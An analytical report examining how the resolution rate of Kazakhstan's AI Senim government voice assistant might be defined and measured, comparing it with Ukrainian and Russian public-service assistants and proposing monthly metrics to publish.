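| Rule | Requests counted as resolved | Who is wrongly counted or left out |
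| --- | --- | --- |
| The user hung up without a transfer | 750 (75%) | Counts people who gave up, even while waiting for an operator |
| The user did not ask for a person | 650 (65%) | Counts people who gave up without asking |
| The user did not return within seven days | 450 (45%) | Counts people who asked a relative instead or believed a wrong answer |
| The user obtained the service | 300 (30%) | Leaves out people who only wanted information or learned that they don't qualify |

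The advertised rate for the same assistant could therefore be 75% or 30%. Government for Citizens may be using any of these rules for its 40%, but my best guess is that it counts hang-ups, since a telephone system can do that automatically.

The rule also affects which requests make up the other 60%. If the corporation includes every call that ended without a transfer in the 40%, AI Senim passed all 15,000 to 18,000 remaining requests to operators. If it leaves out callers who returned, some of the 60% never reached an operator, and the corporation needs fewer staff to handle that group.

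Night calls can raise the resolution rate without any improvement in the answers. Operators at 1414 work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and automated tools handle the other 12 hours, according to eGov.kz. If AI Senim follows the same hours and 10% of its 27,500 requests come at night, nobody could transfer those 2,750 callers to an operator, so a rule based on hang-ups would count them all as resolved. They would make up a quarter of the 11,000 resolved requests, and the daytime rate would be only 33%.

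Counting hang-ups also rewards bad design. If the corporation made the assistant worse at recognising the word "operator", fewer calls would end in a transfer and the published rate would rise.

For callers who want to apply, the best test is whether they obtain the service, but a program that only gives advice has no record of what they do afterwards. The corporation would have to match calls to later applications, which requires personal data, or text callers two weeks later to ask whether they got the document. Checking is easier when the program provides the service itself, as the older voice bot already did in April 2025, according to El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces AI to state services* (2025). That bot's own records should show whether it issued a certificate.

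Staff can estimate how many "resolved" callers gave up by listening to 400 randomly chosen calls from that group. This takes about 20 hours at three minutes per call and gives the share to within five percentage points. The contact centre already records every incoming call to 1414, so the recordings should exist if AI Senim runs on that line.

### Repeat contact

Suppose AI Senim counts 12,000 of 30,000 requests as resolved, but 3,000 of them lead to repeat contact. Only 9,000 stay resolved, and the rate falls from 40% to 30%:

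(12,000 − 3,000) / 30,000 = 0.30

If those 3,000 callers all called AI Senim again in the same month, the 30,000 requests include their second calls. Assuming nobody else called twice, there were 27,000 separate matters, and the assistant settled 9,000 of them, or 33%. Both rates are reasonable, but the corporation should state whether it counts requests or matters.

Repeat contacts are hard to count. The usual method is to look for a second call from the same number about the same service. This misses people who borrow a phone or go to a service centre, and it can count a couple as one person if they share a phone and each ask about their own passport. The count should include calls to operators, since many people who got a bad answer from a machine will try a human next.

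Some repeat contacts are not failures. Checking the status of a document is one of the most used functions of the older robot on 1414. A woman might ask on Monday how to replace her identity card, then ask on Friday whether it is ready. She has received good service both times, so staff should leave out status checks when counting repeat contacts.

A seven-day count is ready soon enough for a monthly report, but it can miss later problems. The father looking for a birth certificate might not visit a service centre until two weeks after his call, and only then discover that a paper is missing. The corporation should therefore revise the count after 30 days. Neither count will include people who wrongly believe that they don't qualify and never call again.

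### Operator time and jobs

If AI Senim resolves 11,000 requests a month and each would have taken an operator three minutes, it saves

11,000 × 3 / 60 = 550 hours

If an operator works 150 hours a month after leave and illness and spends 70% of that time, or 105 hours, on calls, the saving is equivalent to about five full-time posts.

Three minutes is a guess. Calls to a similar service, Azerbaijan's tax call centre, averaged 3 minutes 40 seconds in the first half of 2026, according to the State Tax Service of Azerbaijan's *2026-cı ilin yanvar-iyun ayları üzrə görülmüş işlər haqqında hesabat* (2026) ("Report on work done in January–June 2026"). At that length, AI Senim would save about 670 hours, or just over six posts, but tax questions may take longer than questions about which documents to bring.

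The figures for 1414 suggest much shorter calls, at 93 seconds each, though this is likely too low. In 2023 the contact centre had about 24.3 million requests, excluding the robot's five million uses, and a little over 500 operators. If operators handled all of these requests, each dealt with about 4,050 a month, which leaves 93 seconds per request. At that length, AI Senim would save about 285 hours, or fewer than three posts. But 4,050 requests a month is around 200 per shift, and eGov.kz describes operators as talking to "dozens" of people a day, so many of the requests probably never reached an operator.

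A saving of three to six posts is around 1% of the contact centre's operators. The real saving could be smaller. If a quarter of the 11,000 callers come back and speak to an operator for three minutes each, they use about 138 hours of the operator time saved. Some callers, especially at night, might never have rung an operator without the assistant.

Handovers affect the workload about as much as repeat contacts. If AI Senim passes 16,500 requests to operators with notes good enough to save 30 seconds each, operators save another 138 hours. They lose the same amount if each caller instead spends 30 seconds complaining about the assistant and repeating their request.

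The average wait for a 1414 operator fell from 77 seconds in 2021 to 20 seconds in 2023, when 98.7% of callers got through and received advice. AI Senim is more useful at night than during the day, when it saves callers very little waiting unless queues have grown since 2023.

Total call volume is another way to check whether automation reduces work. After Kenes, an earlier robot on 1414, started work one February, calls and requests fell by 15% in two months, The Astana Times reported. That fall could be seasonal, and requests later rose by 9.3 million between 2021 and 2023. AI Senim resolves about 132,000 a year. With growth that fast, the corporation could use the time saved to handle new requests without cutting any jobs.

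Even a 5% cut at the 1414 contact centre would remove about 25 posts, several times as many as AI Senim could plausibly replace. The choice of posts would matter because the centre has offices in seven cities, including smaller ones such as Kokshetau and Petropavlovsk, and employed 26 people with disabilities in 2024.

### Other assistants

Officials in Ukraine report much higher rates than AI Senim's 40%, but for a different kind of service. The support assistant for Diia, Ukraine's e-government service, answers in a text chat. It handles 85% of requests by itself, according to dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*, which cites Mykhailo Fedorov, then the first deputy prime minister. Other figures in the same article don't match that rate:

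| Count | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Requests the assistant "processes" on its own | 85% |
| Requests closed in July: 198,164 of 251,627 | 79% |
| Dialogues answered independently: over 350,000 of over 500,000 | About 70% |
| July requests closed "without operator participation": 27,800 of 251,627 | 11% |

The 11% may come from a mistake in the article or its translation, since it is so far from the rest. The other three could all be correct if they cover different periods or if "processed" has a broader meaning than "closed". A more convincing sign of success is the 79% fall in operators' workload, to 17,000 unique conversations, although the article doesn't give the period for that either. A later article, dev.ua's *The state gets a voice*, puts the share of requests processed at over 90% and reports that the assistant is getting a voice.

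Answering questions in a support chat is easier than what AI Senim does. Accents and bad phone lines can't garble a typed question, and people can reread the answer. Questions about using an app are also probably more alike than questions about more than 100 public services. The Ukrainian assistant's rate will be a more useful comparison once people start speaking to it.

Diia.AI, the separate assistant on the government portal, has no published resolution rate for its voice function. Users can like or dislike each answer, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine uses these ratings to train the assistant. The ratings could also help measure how well it works, but they would cover only users who rate answers, and some would give a wrong answer a like because it sounded helpful.

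Telephone assistants are a fairer comparison. According to the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine, the Ukrainian employment service's assistant handled about 20% of routine inquiries during business hours in its pilot, plus the out-of-hours calls. The ministry does not report what share of these calls the assistant resolved. It plans to increase the assistant's volume from about 4,000 calls a month to 80,000, roughly three times AI Senim's traffic.

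Russia's Social Fund, which pays pensions and benefits, offers the closest comparison to AI Senim, in both channel and how the rate is defined. Its call-centre assistant handles over 20% of requests without an operator, according to the fund's *Virtual assistant processes one in every five Social Fund requests*. AI Senim's rate is about twice as high, but the Russian assistant can save more work because its call centre receives up to 500,000 requests a day. On such a day, 20% would be 100,000 requests, more than AI Senim resolves in eight months.

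| Assistant | Channel | Published figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Senim | Voice, exact channel unknown | About 40% | Requests "resolved", with no definition found |
| Diia support assistant | Text chat | 85% | Requests "processed" |
| Diia.AI voice function | Web portal | No rate found | – |
| Ukrainian employment service | Telephone | About 20% of routine inquiries in working hours | Calls handled |
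| Social Fund of Russia | Telephone | Over 20% | Requests handled without an operator |

### eGov GPT's 150,000

eGov GPT has a usage figure but no published resolution rate. Pokidaev reports that people used it more than 150,000 times in its first four months, while the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website gives the figure as more than 150,000 citizens. Both accounts come from the same government meeting in August 2026, so one of them probably misdescribes the count.

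If the average person used eGov GPT three times, a figure of 150,000 uses would mean that 50,000 people tried it, with 37,500 uses a month. A figure of 150,000 people would mean 450,000 uses, or 112,500 a month. AI Senim's 25,000 to 30,000 monthly requests could therefore be as much as four-fifths of the traffic of the government's main assistant, or only about a quarter.

Pokidaev reports that requests handled directly by service centre staff fell by around 30%, while the Prime Minister's website reports 30% fewer visits to the centres. A person who comes in and uses a terminal without help counts as a visit but not as a request handled by staff. The website attributes the drop partly to the digitalisation of popular services in general, not to eGov GPT alone.

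### What to publish each month

Government for Citizens could make AI Senim's performance much easier to judge by publishing these measures every month, separately for Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech:

1. **Requests and callers.** Count both, and show how many requests concern services that AI Senim doesn't cover.
2. **How calls end.** Give the number that end after an answer, after a transfer, and while the caller is waiting for a person. Show night calls separately.
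3. **Resolution rate.** Print the rule next to the percentage, and keep the old rule alongside any new one for at least a year.
4. **Repeat contact.** Report the share of "resolved" callers who return within seven days about the same matter, including those who ring an operator, and revise it after 30 days.
5. **Handover.** Give the average wait and the share of callers who reach an operator after asking for one.
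6. **Correct answers.** Have staff check a random sample of calls, and report serious errors separately.

Much of this should need no new system. The corporation has already published 1414's waiting times and the share of callers who get through, and Azerbaijan's tax service reports what happened to missed calls, including how many people rang again and got an answer. Measuring repeat contact and correct answers would take the most extra work, but would also help most to explain the 40%.
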